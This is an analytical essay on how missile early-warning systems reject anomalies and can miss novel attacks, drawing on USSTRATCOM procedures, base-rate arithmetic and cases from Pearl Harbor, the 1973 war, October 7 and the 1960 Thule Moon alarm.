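# Rejecting Anomalies and Recognizing New Kinds of Attack in Early Warning

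## How missile warning systems sort attacks from noise

A missile warning system is the network of sensors, computers and command posts that a government uses to detect missile launches and judge whether it is under attack. In the American system, satellites detect the heat of rocket motors, ground radars track the objects the rockets carry up, and officers at a few command centers decide what to report to the president. Most of what the sensors pick up has nothing to do with an attack. Sunlight, aurora, wildfires, space launches, falling rocket stages and computer faults can produce suspicious signals, and the operators have to reject nearly all of them, often within minutes.

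Operators can also dismiss a new weapon as noise. They recognize a missile largely by comparing it with records of earlier missiles of its type, and no such records exist for a weapon that nobody has fired before.

An *anomaly* is an observation that the system's model of expected events does not explain, whatever its cause. An anomaly caused by the sensor, the software or a harmless natural source is an *artefact*. A *novel attack type* is a real attack that uses a weapon or method for which the system has no class or model. A *rejection rule* is any rule that stops the system from processing data further because they do not fit expectations. For example, a radar ignores detections outside its gate, which is a set range of position, speed or altitude. A *false alarm* is a report of an attack that is not happening, and a *miss* is a failure to report a real attack. A stricter rejection rule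 usually reduces false alarms but increases misses.

In September 2011, US Strategic Command (USSTRATCOM), then the headquarters responsible for missile warning, set out its procedures in a 111-page document called SI 534-16. The Nautilus Institute, a security research group, obtained a redacted copy in 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act. Its director, Peter Hayes, reviews the document point by point in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (2026). He cautions that newer orders may have superseded the instruction, though he thinks its basic design still holds. Responsibilities have changed since 2011. According to Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), Space Force units now run the sensors and report to US Space Command's warning centers and to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses attacks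 on North America.

SI 534-16 divides warning into detection, discrimination and notification. Each role has what Strategic Command called an anomalous report rate, which is tied to how well the system performs that role. Operators can adjust that relationship, but the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

### Detection

If a large missile is launched from a silo in the interior of Asia, the first sensor to detect it is probably an infrared satellite in geosynchronous orbit, about 23,000 miles up, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation. According to the US military's space doctrine manual, *JP 3-14*, a satellite there can view 42% of the Earth's surface, up to latitudes of roughly 77 to 81 degrees. Satellites on long elliptical orbits cover the polar gap. Air University's *AU-18 Space Primer* (2023) describes how relay stations pass the data to a control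 station at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, where a crew verifies the report and sends it to the command centers.

To tell whether heat came from a missile, the warning system compared its infrared signature with signatures previously observed from Soviet missiles. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater described this step in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), after investigating a run of false alerts. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground gave similar signatures. The detectors had to be sensitive enough to miss no launch without flooding the operators with irrelevant data, a balance the senators called "a continuing problem". Newer sensors have since eased the problem somewhat, and Air University credits them with higher sensitivity and fewer false targets from reflected sunlight.

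Strategic Command follows the same logic in defining detection as the identification of a "mission event", such as a missile launch or a nuclear explosion, against noise and the known population of satellites. The instruction lists aurora, solar glare and interference as noise. When noise or a satellite resembles a mission event, the sensor or its operator may report it by mistake. According to the passage that Hayes reproduces, the best detection comes from "recognizing mission event characteristics and eliminating anomalous event reporting".

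That sentence treats anomalous reports as mistakes to remove. An anomalous report in Strategic Command's sense starts with something harmless that looks like a launch. A new type of attack can be the opposite, something dangerous that does not look like a launch, and the sentence does not cover that case. The obvious fix for the first problem is to require a closer match to known characteristics before anyone reports an event, but this makes the second problem worse because it screens out unfamiliar weapons along with the artefacts.

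The known characteristics change. USSTRATCOM's *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004), an earlier directive on regional warning, drew its criteria for a valid event from actual launches and offered them as general guidelines. It also required staff to identify and install new missile profiles quickly, because the threat was "constantly changing". This works well for a missile that intelligence officers have watched in tests, but it cannot help with one whose first observed flight is the attack. Statisticians would call both cases *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to build a system and the data it receives in use. In machine learning, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the attempt to notice that an input comes from a different source than the training data.

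Operators also rule out many events as attacks because they know about them in advance. Strategic Command set aside planned American and Canadian launches as "domestic" events, along with foreign launches scheduled from US or Canadian test ranges. Air University notes that objects falling out of orbit can cause both American and Russian warning systems to falsely indicate a missile threat. The US space operations center therefore predicts when such objects will come down and notifies the Pentagon's command center.

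### Discrimination

The missile is now a mission event, and the next role is to decide whether it matters. Discrimination in SI 534-16 means analysing features such as location and direction of flight to separate events that threaten US interests from those that do not. (Missile defense engineers use the word differently. In *MDA Discrimination* (2010), a study for the US Missile Defense Agency, it means picking out real warheads among decoys.)

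Strategic Command defined a missile threat broadly, as any missile event that could threaten North America, waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, US forces, national security interests or allies. Every other missile event is a non-threat. The broad definition offers some protection, since a missile on an odd trajectory that might reach an ally still counts as a threat. But there is no category for a missile event that nobody can yet classify. The procedure for suspected attacks on satellites has one. Air University lists "concern" as a possible assessment between "no" and "yes", for events that need more study while forces take precautions.

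A missile heading for North America should next rise into the beams of early warning radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain, and an older one in North Dakota. In Hart and Goldwater's timeline, satellites detect an intercontinental missile shortly after launch, the northern radars detect it several minutes later, and the whole flight lasts about 30 minutes. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast leaves much less time.

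Confirming an attack with two physically different kinds of sensor is called *dual phenomenology*. The satellite detects heat from a burning motor, and the radar detects radio waves reflected by a solid object. Sunlight glinting off a cloud can look like a burning motor to the satellite but gives the radar nothing to track, so a false alarm requires two unrelated errors that agree. Space Operations Command still relies on this method because, according to its directive, the satellites' outputs "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning".

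The check can wrongly reject an attack by a new kind of weapon. Analysts designed it around missiles that burn hot and then coast high enough for the radars to find them. If a weapon lacks either feature, one of the sensors will detect nothing, which is the same result that normally identifies an artefact.

### Notification

Notification means telling the command centers who launched what, when and where. In 1980, duty officers at four command posts then conferred by telephone in up to three stages. They first evaluated the data in a *missile display conference*. If the NORAD commander thought a threat was possible, a *threat assessment conference* brought in more senior people and began steps to protect forces. The last stage, a *missile attack conference*, brought in the president.

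Hart and Goldwater reported that there were 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979 and 78 more on detections that might have threatened North America, over four a day in all. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 on possible threats. Only four events in those eighteen months led to a threat assessment conference, and no event had ever led to a missile attack conference. One of the four was a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Another was a Soviet training launch of four submarine missiles, one of which produced an unusual projection of where it might land. The other two came from inside the warning system, one from simulated attack data that had got into NORAD's computer and the other from a faulty chip.

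NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. On June 3, 1980, the chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s, and bomber crews started their engines. Within minutes the command posts concluded that the data were false, because the sensors showed no missiles, different posts had received different numbers, and the numbers followed no sequence that a real launch would produce. All three reasons were good, but a rule like the third might also reject a real attack of a new kind. The senators credited the controllers with recognizing bad data, but they were uneasy and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that arrived behind a stream of erroneous data.

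### Theater and strategic warning

Strategic Command set different standards for theater and strategic warning. Theater warning serves troops and allies within range of shorter-range missiles, which may arrive a few minutes after launch. The instruction prescribes "assured" warning for them, which prioritizes the fastest possible report despite "the increased likelihood of false event reports". Strategic warning supports decisions about nuclear forces, and its reports must be timely, accurate, continuous and "unambiguous".

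The strategic and theater warning systems share much of their equipment. The Buckley control station feeds both, so they differ mostly in their rules for releasing a report. Operators in the theater system normally have to take two separate actions to send a warning, such as pressing the release button twice, and in a crisis the site commander may reduce that to one. Hayes worries that an error let through under the looser standard could spread into the strategic system, which is more centralized than it was in the 1980s.

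SI 534-16 also names the errors that a theater reporting unit can make:

- A *false report* is a released missile report that does not meet the release criteria, or whose event did not occur.
- A *mission failure* is a missile event that meets the release criteria but that an operator does not release.
- *Event mistyping* is a wrong label at the final report, such as placing a theater missile in the separate "combined early warning" class or the reverse. Censors blacked out parts of the other examples.

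The first two resemble a false alarm and a miss, but both are defined by the release criteria. Read literally, this means that reporting a real attack by a weapon the criteria do not cover is a false report, and failing to report it is not a mission failure. In 2004, USSTRATCOM counted a report as false only if it failed the criteria and the event also did not occur, so a correct report of such an attack would not have been false. The change may just be loose drafting, and an officer who correctly reported an attack probably would not be reprimanded. Still, a unit that tracks its performance with the current definitions will collect evidence about its false reports and almost none about the attacks its criteria would exclude.

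Several writers doubt that the strategic standard can be met. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, argues from Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War that planning around unambiguous warning gives policymakers a false sense of security. Hayes calls the assumption "likely often misleading if not delusional" because real information usually arrives degraded. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect the United States to use AI to combine sensor data, with the aim of reducing false positives and confirming threats faster. These improvements apply to known threats and do not settle how the software should handle an event that resembles none of them.

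### Base rates and the cost of an alarm

The case against reporting every anomaly rests mostly on arithmetic. Nobody outside the government knows how many events the system now detects and dismisses each day, so the figures below are invented.

Suppose that the sensors register 10,000 events a year and the system flags 1% of them as anomalous, which makes 100 flags. Suppose also that the chance of a novel attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, and that the system would flag such an attack 90% of the time. Then:

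- expected attacks among the year's flags: 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009
- chance that a given flag is an attack: 0.0009 ÷ 100 = 0.000009, or about 1 in 110,000

The detector in this example is good, with 90% sensitivity, but almost all its flags are still artefacts because attacks are so rare. A stricter filter can raise the chance that a flag is a real attack only by missing more attacks. If it cut the flags to 10 a year and the sensitivity to 50%, each flag would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being an attack, and half of all novel attacks would go unflagged.

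A second sensor helps more. If the radar confirms 90% of real attacks and 1 in 1,000 artefacts, confirmation multiplies the odds that a flag is an attack by 900, which raises the chance to about 1 in 120. If the weapon is so unfamiliar that the radar confirms only 10% of such attacks, the chance after confirmation drops to about 1 in 1,100.

Whether to sound an alarm depends on costs as well. Write *p* for the chance that a flag is an attack. An alarm pays only if

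*p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm.

If 1 in 110,000 alerts is a real attack, responding to every alert makes sense only if a miss is at least about 110,000 times as bad as a false alarm. That is easy to believe when the response is a telephone conference, which explains why officers in 1979 could sensibly hold four a day. The same reasoning explains the theater standard, since a false alarm there may mean a needless trip to a shelter, while a miss may mean deaths.

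The rule is much less helpful for the highest-level alarms, which could lead a president to launch. A miss might mean absorbing a nuclear attack without warning, and a false alarm might mean starting a nuclear war. If the two errors are equally bad, *p* has to exceed one half, and no single flag in the example comes near that. But nobody knows that they are equally bad. A government that fears losing its forces on the ground will consider a miss far worse, while one with submarines safely at sea has less reason to. These judgments are inputs to the rule, which provides no way to check them.

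The yearly chance of an attack, *p*, is also poorly known. The first American warning satellites of the present type went up in the early 1970s, and no nuclear missile has struck North America since. If *p* were constant, about 55 quiet years would be surprising (less than 5% likely) only if *p* were above roughly 1 in 19. Any lower value fits the record. A flag in the example has about a 1 in 2,200 chance of being an attack if *p* is 1 in 20, but about 1 in 11 million if *p* is 1 in 100,000. The ratio of harms at which an alarm becomes worthwhile changes by the same factor of 5,000. And *p* is surely not constant, since it rises in a crisis by an amount nobody has measured. The 90% sensitivity is at least as uncertain, because engineers cannot test a detector on a weapon they have not imagined.

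A monograph from the National Intelligence University (2024) urges warning analysts to focus on "possibilities over probabilities". This is reasonable advice when there is no track record from which to estimate a probability. But since every one of the year's 100 flags is a possible attack, the advice does not help a duty officer decide which one to spend the next ten minutes on.

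## Pearl Harbor, Yom Kippur and October 7: warnings that were explained away

Before three well-documented surprise attacks, the defenders had evidence of what was coming but explained it as something ordinary and familiar. Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the US fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on December 7, 1941. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973, the Jewish holiday of Yom Kippur. Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. In each case people received the evidence and often discussed it, whereas a rejection rule such as a radar's gate removes data before anyone sees it.

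### The radar contact at Opana

The US Army was operating six mobile radar sets on Oahu in December 1941. The one at Opana, near the northern tip, had been there about two weeks. Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott had been alone with it since noon on December 6, with orders to operate it from 4 to 7 on Sunday morning. Lockard had worked with the equipment since August, and Elliott was new. They reported by telephone to an information center at Fort Shafter, where plotters marked aircraft on a board. The officer there was Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot on his second shift.

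All three men later testified under oath. Tyler's account is in the Roberts Commission's *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler*, Lockard's in the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of First Lt. Joseph Lockard*, and Elliott's in the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack's *Testimony of George E. Elliott, Jr*. They disagree by some minutes, but the sequence is clear:

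- 7:00. The plotters at Fort Shafter packed up and went to breakfast. At Opana the truck to camp was late, so Lockard left the radar on to let Elliott practice.
- 7:02. An echo appeared about 136 miles away, slightly east of due north. It was the largest Lockard had ever seen. It resembled the main pulse, the spike that the transmitter itself makes on the screen, so he suspected a fault and checked the set. He found nothing wrong and decided that it must be a flight of some sort.
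- Between about 7:04 and 7:10. Elliott wanted to report the flight. Lockard objected that their duty period was over, then gave in. Nobody answered the direct line. On the administrative line Elliott reached the switchboard operator, who thought everyone had left but went to look and found Tyler.
- Between 7:15 and 7:20. Lockard gave Tyler the direction, the distance and the apparent size. Tyler thought for a moment and told him not to worry about it.
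- About 7:20 to 7:40. Lockard wanted to shut down, but Elliott insisted on carrying on. They tracked the planes to about 20 miles, where echoes from the mountains hid them.
- About 7:45. The two men left for breakfast. They took the log with them because they were proud of the range and wanted to show it off.
- 7:55. The attack began. Tyler had heard noise outside, gone to look, and taken the planes for Navy bombers at practice.

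The length of the delay at Opana is uncertain because the two men's accounts conflict. Elliott remembered seven or eight minutes between the first echo and the call, while Lockard remembered calling when the planes were at 132 miles, only four miles closer than at the first echo. To reach Pearl Harbor at 7:55, the planes would have covered four miles in under two minutes and at least 20 miles in eight minutes.

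Tyler's knowledge of friendly aircraft is also less certain than the usual story suggests. According to the *Report of Navy Court of Inquiry*, published by the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack in 1946, he had heard indirectly that a flight of B-17 bombers was on its way from California. But Tyler told the Roberts Commission that he had only suspected the flight, because he had heard a local radio station on his way to work. According to the National WWII Museum's *Kermit Tyler*, a friend in the bomber force had told him that the station played Hawaiian music without a break whenever bombers were flying in, to guide them.

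Tyler's inference was clever, and he was right that the B-17s were coming. They arrived during the attack with no ammunition. But he testified that he thought the planes were off course and "maybe working out some problem", so he had noticed a discrepancy at the time and added an assumption to explain it. He also thought the Navy might have a task force in the area, and the Navy usually kept such movements secret from the Army.

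Lockard acted better than the story's reputation suggests. He considered whether the signal was an artefact, tested for that and correctly ruled it out. Tyler could not test his explanation, because the information center had no way to track friendly planes near Oahu or tell them from hostile ones. In the terms of the American warning procedures, this was a failure of discrimination after a successful detection.

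The Navy Court doubted that the radar contact could have been useful, because someone would have had to identify the planes as hostile and pass the news quickly through a barely organized system. The writer Thurston Clarke, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, said the Army's fighters were on four hours' notice. If someone had correctly guessed at 7:20 that the planes were hostile, there would have been 35 minutes before the attack, enough for gunners to reach their posts, though the court thought a higher state of readiness on the ships would have added little.

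### The submarine and the torpedoes

The Navy had its own warning when the minesweeper Condor sighted a periscope near the harbor entrance at 3:50 and signaled the destroyer Ward, according to *Navy Action Reports Tell the Story of Pearl Harbor Attack* (Lockwood, 2014). *USS Ward, Report of Pearl Harbor Attack* (U.S. Navy, 1941) puts the Ward's own sighting at 6:37 and its first shots at 6:45. The Ward sank its target, a Japanese midget submarine.

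William Outerbridge, the Ward's captain, first reported only that his ship had dropped depth charges on a submarine. He then worried, as he told the Hewitt Inquiry in *Submarine Contacts Outside Pearl Harbor, December 7th, 1941*, that officers ashore would think he had attacked a blackfish or a whale. So at 6:53 he sent a second message, adding that the ship had fired on the submarine. A crew wouldn't fire a deck gun at something entirely underwater, so this implied that they had seen the submarine.

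Naval headquarters logged the submarine report at 7:12. Nobody had confirmed any of the many submarine reports from the previous twelve months, so, according to Lockwood, officers treated this one like the rest. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 001* is less critical of the officers, noting that a watch officer quickly ordered out another destroyer, but that busy telephone lines and repeated requests for confirmation slowed everything else. Admiral Husband Kimmel, the fleet's commander, heard about the report at 7:35.

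By 7:20 the Navy had a report of a fight with a submarine at the harbor mouth, and the Army had a report of a very large flight of planes. Tyler told nobody about the planes, so the officers who were trying to confirm the Ward's message could not connect the two. The Navy Court was right that a single submarine did not suggest an air attack, but Tyler's conclusion about the planes depended on assuming the country was at peace, and a destroyer had been shelling a foreign submarine half an hour earlier. The court's report places the sinking about 20 minutes before the air raid, more than 45 minutes later than the Ward's record does, and so understates the lost opportunity.

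The one truly novel element of the attack was the torpedoes the planes carried. On February 15, 1941, the Chief of Naval Operations advised Kimmel, in *Anti-torpedo baffles for protection against torpedo plane attacks, Pearl Harbor* (1941), that an aircraft torpedo needed at least 75 feet of water, because it dives before it levels out. Pearl Harbor was about 45 feet deep, so he saw less need for nets around the ships. On June 13 his office corrected this advice in *Anti-torpedo baffles for protection against torpedo plane attacks* (1941), reporting that American and British torpedoes had made good runs after much shallower dives and that no depth could guarantee safety. But the letter still called an attack in 60 feet or more "much more likely", citing the British raid on the Italian fleet at Taranto, where most of the torpedoes fell in 78 to 90 feet of water.

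The Japanese had built a torpedo for shallow water. The Navy Court blamed it for by far the greatest part of the damage to the ships and classed it as a secret weapon, like the magnetic mine and the robot bomb. In January 1941 the Secretary of the Navy had already ranked bombing and torpedo attack from the air as the two gravest dangers to the base. By June his staff knew that the 75-foot rule was wrong, but they did not reverse the conclusion about nets they had drawn from it.

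### Signals and noise

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the standard account of this warning failure. She borrowed the terms *signal* and *noise* from communications engineering. A signal is a piece of evidence that points to a particular danger or enemy intention, and noise is the mass of irrelevant or contradictory evidence around it. In her view, the United States had enough signals in 1941 but failed to pick them out from the noise.

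Noise in this sense can be true. The fleet received a dispatch on November 24 that mentioned the Philippines and Guam, and the "war warning" of November 27 listed the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and possibly Borneo. Japan did attack the Philippines, Guam and Malaya within a day of Pearl Harbor. The warnings were sound intelligence about one part of the Japanese plan, but they drew attention away from the attack on Pearl Harbor. Kimmel's staff also correctly judged that attacking American territory would be a strategic blunder because it would unite the public against Japan, but they wrongly concluded that Japan would not do it.

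Officials explained away other evidence too. In January 1941 the US ambassador in Tokyo passed on a rumor of a planned surprise attack on Pearl Harbor. His embassy discounted it, reasoning that the Japanese were unlikely to gossip about a real plan. The Army in Hawaii thought the November warnings were about sabotage and parked its planes close together, which made them easier to guard but slower to launch.

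The economist Thomas Schelling's foreword to Wohlstetter's book, partly reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), lists the ingredients of surprise. They include procrastination, internal disagreement and contingencies that everyone assumes somebody else is handling. "Some measure of genuine novelty introduced by the enemy" comes near the end of the list. That placement suits Opana, where ordinary planes were misidentified, but it suits the torpedoes less well because their novelty mattered more.

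### The Concept of 1973

Israel's military intelligence directorate had a more explicit theory of what its enemies would do. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the war under the president of Israel's Supreme Court, called it "the Concept" in its interim report of April 1974. It had two premises:

1. Egypt would not go to war until it could strike deep inside Israel from the air, especially at the main airfields. In practice this meant waiting for long-range aircraft and missiles.
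2. Syria would not launch a major attack without Egypt.

It follows that until Egypt had those weapons, there would be no major war on either front. The logic is valid, and the first premise came from excellent intelligence. In *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), the political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph traces that premise to secret Egyptian material. Much of it came from Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of Egypt's former president Nasser, who spied for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. The premise accurately described Egyptian policy for a time. But in October 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to fight a limited war without waiting for the bombers. His army would cross the Suez Canal and stay under the cover of its anti-aircraft missiles. Israel received reports of the change, but its analysts kept the premise.

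The second premise made the error worse. Because Syria would not attack alone, analysts could dismiss evidence from the Syrian front on the strength of what they believed about Egypt. Over the following weeks they found an explanation for each new sign:

| 1973 | What Israel learned | How military intelligence explained it |
|---|---|---|
| From mid-September | Syria was massing forces opposite the Golan Heights | Syria feared an Israeli strike, having lost a dozen jets in an air battle on September 13 |
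| September 25 | King Hussein of Jordan told Prime Minister Golda Meir that Syrian units were in position to attack | Syria would not fight without Egypt |
| October 1 to 5 | Egypt was moving troops, guns and bridging equipment to the canal | Egypt was holding a large annual exercise |
| October 4 to 5 | The Soviet Union was flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria | Moscow feared an Israeli attack, or had quarreled with its allies |

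Egypt had announced the exercise and had held others like it. During 1973 it had also repeatedly called up reservists and sent them home. Each episode made the next look more routine, which helped Egypt's planners.

Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, a young intelligence officer at Israel's Southern Command, read the evidence differently. On October 1 and 3 he wrote papers arguing that the exercise could be a cover for war, but his superior did not send them on to headquarters. On October 5 the directorate's own analysts produced a long report that described the Egyptian deployment in alarming detail. Yet near the end, in a paragraph that became notorious in Israel, they judged that the probability of an Egyptian attack was low.

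General David Elazar, the chief of staff, put the regular army on its highest alert that day. He did not yet ask for a general call-up of the reserves, who made up most of Israel's army, because he expected a clearer sign to come first. According to Bar-Joseph, he expected one partly because he believed that a set of secret listening devices in Egypt was switched on, and the lack of warning from them reassured him. General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had kept the devices off for most of the crisis for fear that Egypt would discover them, and had let his superiors think they were on.

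The alert of the previous spring also influenced Elazar. There had been similar signs of war in April and May 1973. Elazar took them seriously, and the army moved its emergency stores closer to the fronts and hurried to form new units, at considerable expense. Zeira correctly predicted that there would be no war. Betts (1978) notes in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that Israeli commanders had thought an attack more likely in May than they did in October. Because he had been wrong in May, Elazar lost credibility with the intelligence officers and complained that he could no longer argue effectively against them.

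The apparent false alarm in May was only weak evidence that Zeira had better judgment than Elazar, because Zeira would have made the same prediction whether he understood Egypt well or simply never expected war. Most months pass without an attack, so a forecaster who always predicts peace will have a good record until an attack comes. The alarm may not even have been false, since historians disagree about whether Sadat seriously planned to attack that spring and then put it off.

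Marwan met the head of the Mossad in London on the night of October 5 and told him that war would begin the next day. Israel began a large call-up on the morning of October 6, and the attack came at about 2 p.m. The Agranat Commission blamed military intelligence for stubbornly adhering to the Concept and for assuring the army that it could give enough warning to mobilize. The army had built its defense plans on that assurance. The commission recommended removing Zeira and Elazar from their posts.

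### October 7, 2023

Fifty years later, Israel had the enemy's plan, which it had lacked in 1973. In *Israel Knew Hamas's Attack Plan More Than a Year Ago* (2023), Bergman and Goldman of The New York Times reported on a document of about 40 pages that Israeli officials had code-named "Jericho Wall". It described an opening barrage of rockets, drones to knock out the cameras and remote-controlled guns along the Gaza border, and gunmen crossing by paraglider, by motorcycle and on foot. Israeli officers had read the plan and judged it beyond Hamas's abilities, but Hamas followed it closely on October 7.

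In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, warned that a Hamas training exercise matched the plan. A colonel responsible for Gaza praised her work but dismissed the scenario as imaginary. In 1973, analysts had decided that preparations for war were only an exercise. The colonel made a different mistake, misjudging what a real exercise was for.

The Israeli army published the main findings of its inquiries in February 2025. For years its intelligence officers had believed that Hamas was deterred, that it wanted calm and economic relief in Gaza, and that the border barrier would stop a large raid. The worst case the army had prepared for was an incursion at up to eight points, but Hamas used around 60 routes. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, published a summary of its inquiry the following month. The agency had received versions of the Hamas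 plan in 2018 and 2022 but had not turned either into a scenario for its staff to watch for.

The best-known sign from the last night is that dozens of Hamas fighters activated Israeli SIM cards, which would let their phones work inside Israel. The army and the Shin Bet have both pointed out that fighters had done this before without attacking. Other evidence suggested that Hamas was behaving normally. Senior commanders, including the chief of staff, conferred by phone in the early hours and considered whether the activity might be another exercise or a precaution against an Israeli strike. They asked for more information and planned to discuss it again in the morning. The Shin Bet sent a small team south before Hamas attacked at about 6:30 a.m.

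In November 2025 a panel under Sami Turgeman, a retired general, reviewed the army's inquiries and found several of them inadequate. It described a long-standing failure across the organization and criticized the handling of the Jericho Wall plan in particular. All of these bodies had reasons to shape the account, since the army and the Shin Bet were investigating themselves. But their central finding, that they had the information and explained it away, is against their interest.

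### Hindsight

Warnings are easy to find once the outcome is known. Wohlstetter made this point in a passage that the UNC School of Information and Library Science's *Organizational Culture; PROs and CONs* (2021) sets for students. A signal is always clear after the event, because we know which disaster it pointed to, but before the event it is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". Investigators start from the attack and work backward through the files, so they collect the reports that pointed to it. They rarely count the equally alarming reports that came to nothing, such as the year of unconfirmed reports of submarines off Oahu.

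Betts took the argument further and concluded that intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence is ambiguous, and leaders often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. The usual remedies create problems of their own. If analysts always assume the worst, for example, they will raise many false alarms like the one in May 1973 for each real attack like the one that October. Even a successful warning can look like a false alarm, since an enemy who sees that he has lost surprise may cancel the attack. Betts also cites the story of a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every prediction of war, and boasted that he had been wrong only twice.

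The objection is strong against anyone who claims that the attacks were obvious. It does less to show that all of the evidence was equally ambiguous. What matters is how much more likely a piece of evidence is if an attack is coming than if it is not. Statisticians call this the *likelihood ratio*, and it tells us how much to change the odds:

odds of attack after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if an attack is coming ÷ probability of the evidence if not).

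Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of war in early October 1973 was 1 in 100. Egypt would certainly mass troops at the canal before an attack, but it would also do so in 90% of its large exercises. Massed troops are therefore only about 1.1 times as likely before an attack as during an exercise, and seeing them barely raises the chance of war. Now suppose the Soviet Union would evacuate its advisers' families before half of all attacks but during only 1 exercise in 200. An evacuation is then 100 times as likely before an attack as during an exercise, and seeing one raises the chance of war to just over one half. An analyst who gives the two indicators similar weight, noting that each has an innocent explanation, misses that the evacuation is much stronger evidence of war.

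Knowing that the war happened may have influenced my choice of numbers. A fairer test is whether people at the time noticed that the innocent explanation was strained, and in several cases they did. Outerbridge reworded his message because he knew a whale could explain the first version. Zeira had several possible explanations for the Soviet flights but was sure of none. The analyst in Unit 8200 compared the exercise with the plan in July, three months before the attack. The SIM cards fail this test, at least on their own, because they had produced false alarms before.

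The strength of evidence needed also depends on the action it is meant to justify. A general call-up in Israel is enormously expensive, so it was reasonable to want strong evidence first. But Tyler could have telephoned a superior without doing any harm, and Zeira could have switched on the listening devices with some risk to the devices. Under the rule that weighs the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm, steps with so little downside make sense even when an attack is quite unlikely. Some doubt that the planes were B-17s was reason enough for Tyler to ask someone, even if he didn't know they were Japanese.

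## The Moon, sunlight and a Norwegian rocket: anomalies that were harmless

People who explain away a strange signal are usually right. In 1958 the US Air Force tested the Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of Arctic radars built to detect Soviet bombers. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975) report in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* that American aircraft flew through the line 73 times and the main search radars detected every flight. But the automatic alarms on those radars went off about 9,750 times, and only 14% of the alarms seemed genuine. Clouds, ice floes and electronic interference probably caused many of the rest. Another type of radar on the line sometimes gave four false alarms a minute, and its operators lost confidence in it.

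A system that rejects too few anomalies can also miss an attack, because its operators stop believing the alarms. The Moon in 1960, sunlit clouds in 1983 and a research rocket in 1995 each set off a serious alarm, and rejecting it was right.

### Thule, October 1960

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) was the first American radar network for detecting intercontinental missiles. Its first station, at Thule in Greenland, began initial operations on October 1, 1960. The Air Force's 1957 request, described in Ray's official Air Force history, *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, was for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, and it did not mention the Moon.

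Thule's detection radars sent out two flat, fan-shaped beams, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7. A rising missile would cross the lower fan and then the upper one, and a computer would work out its path and where it would land. On October 5 the Moon rose through the lower fan and reached the upper one 20 minutes later. NORAD's command post received a level-five alarm, the highest at the time.

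The radar misjudged the Moon's distance because it timed each echo from the latest pulse it had sent. A radar converts the delay between a pulse and its echo into a distance, which works if every echo returns before the next pulse leaves. An echo from the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds, and by then the radar has sent many more pulses, so the delay it measures is too short.

Suppose, for illustration, that the pulses are 35 milliseconds apart. Radio waves travel 300,000 km a second and have to go out and back, so the longest distance the radar can measure correctly is 5,250 km. If the Moon is 386,000 km away, the radar sends 73 more pulses before the echo returns, and

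apparent distance = 386,000 − (73 × 5,250) = 2,750 km.

That is a believable distance for a Soviet missile seen from Greenland. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* said the echoes looked exactly like those from much nearer missiles, but at most the distance matched. In his memoir *BMEWS*, the former Thule technician McManus (1996) recalls that the angles, speeds and frequency shifts did not fit the computer's model of a threat. The number of echoes overwhelmed the computer anyway. The timing was also wrong for a missile, which at 2,750 km away would climb the distance of about 170 km from one fan to the other in about a minute, not 20.

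Accounts of the alarm's size differ widely. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports dozens of missiles, Time's *Actuals* more than a hundred unknown objects, and McManus thousands of threat warnings. McManus also remembers NORAD locking the doors of its Cheyenne Mountain headquarters for several hours. That cannot be right, because NORAD was still working from Ent Air Force Base.

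According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015), the system reported an attack with 99.9% certainty. Such a figure can account only for explanations the designers have considered. Their omission of the Moon was somewhat understandable, because radars had only recently become powerful enough for its echoes to matter. *Assessment of Ballistic Missile Defense Program* (1961), by the Pentagon's research office (ODDR&E), noted that detecting a lunar echo had been remarkable a few years earlier, but that these echoes were now a nuisance that "must be screened out".

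There are also two explanations for why NORAD's officers did not believe the alarm. In the popular version, repeated in Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, NORAD's deputy commander, Roy Slemon, reasoned that the Soviets would not attack while their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in the target area, at the United Nations in New York. Ray says the staff treated the alarm as false because the computer never predicted any impacts. Both may be true, but the second reason is better because it did not depend on where Khrushchev was.

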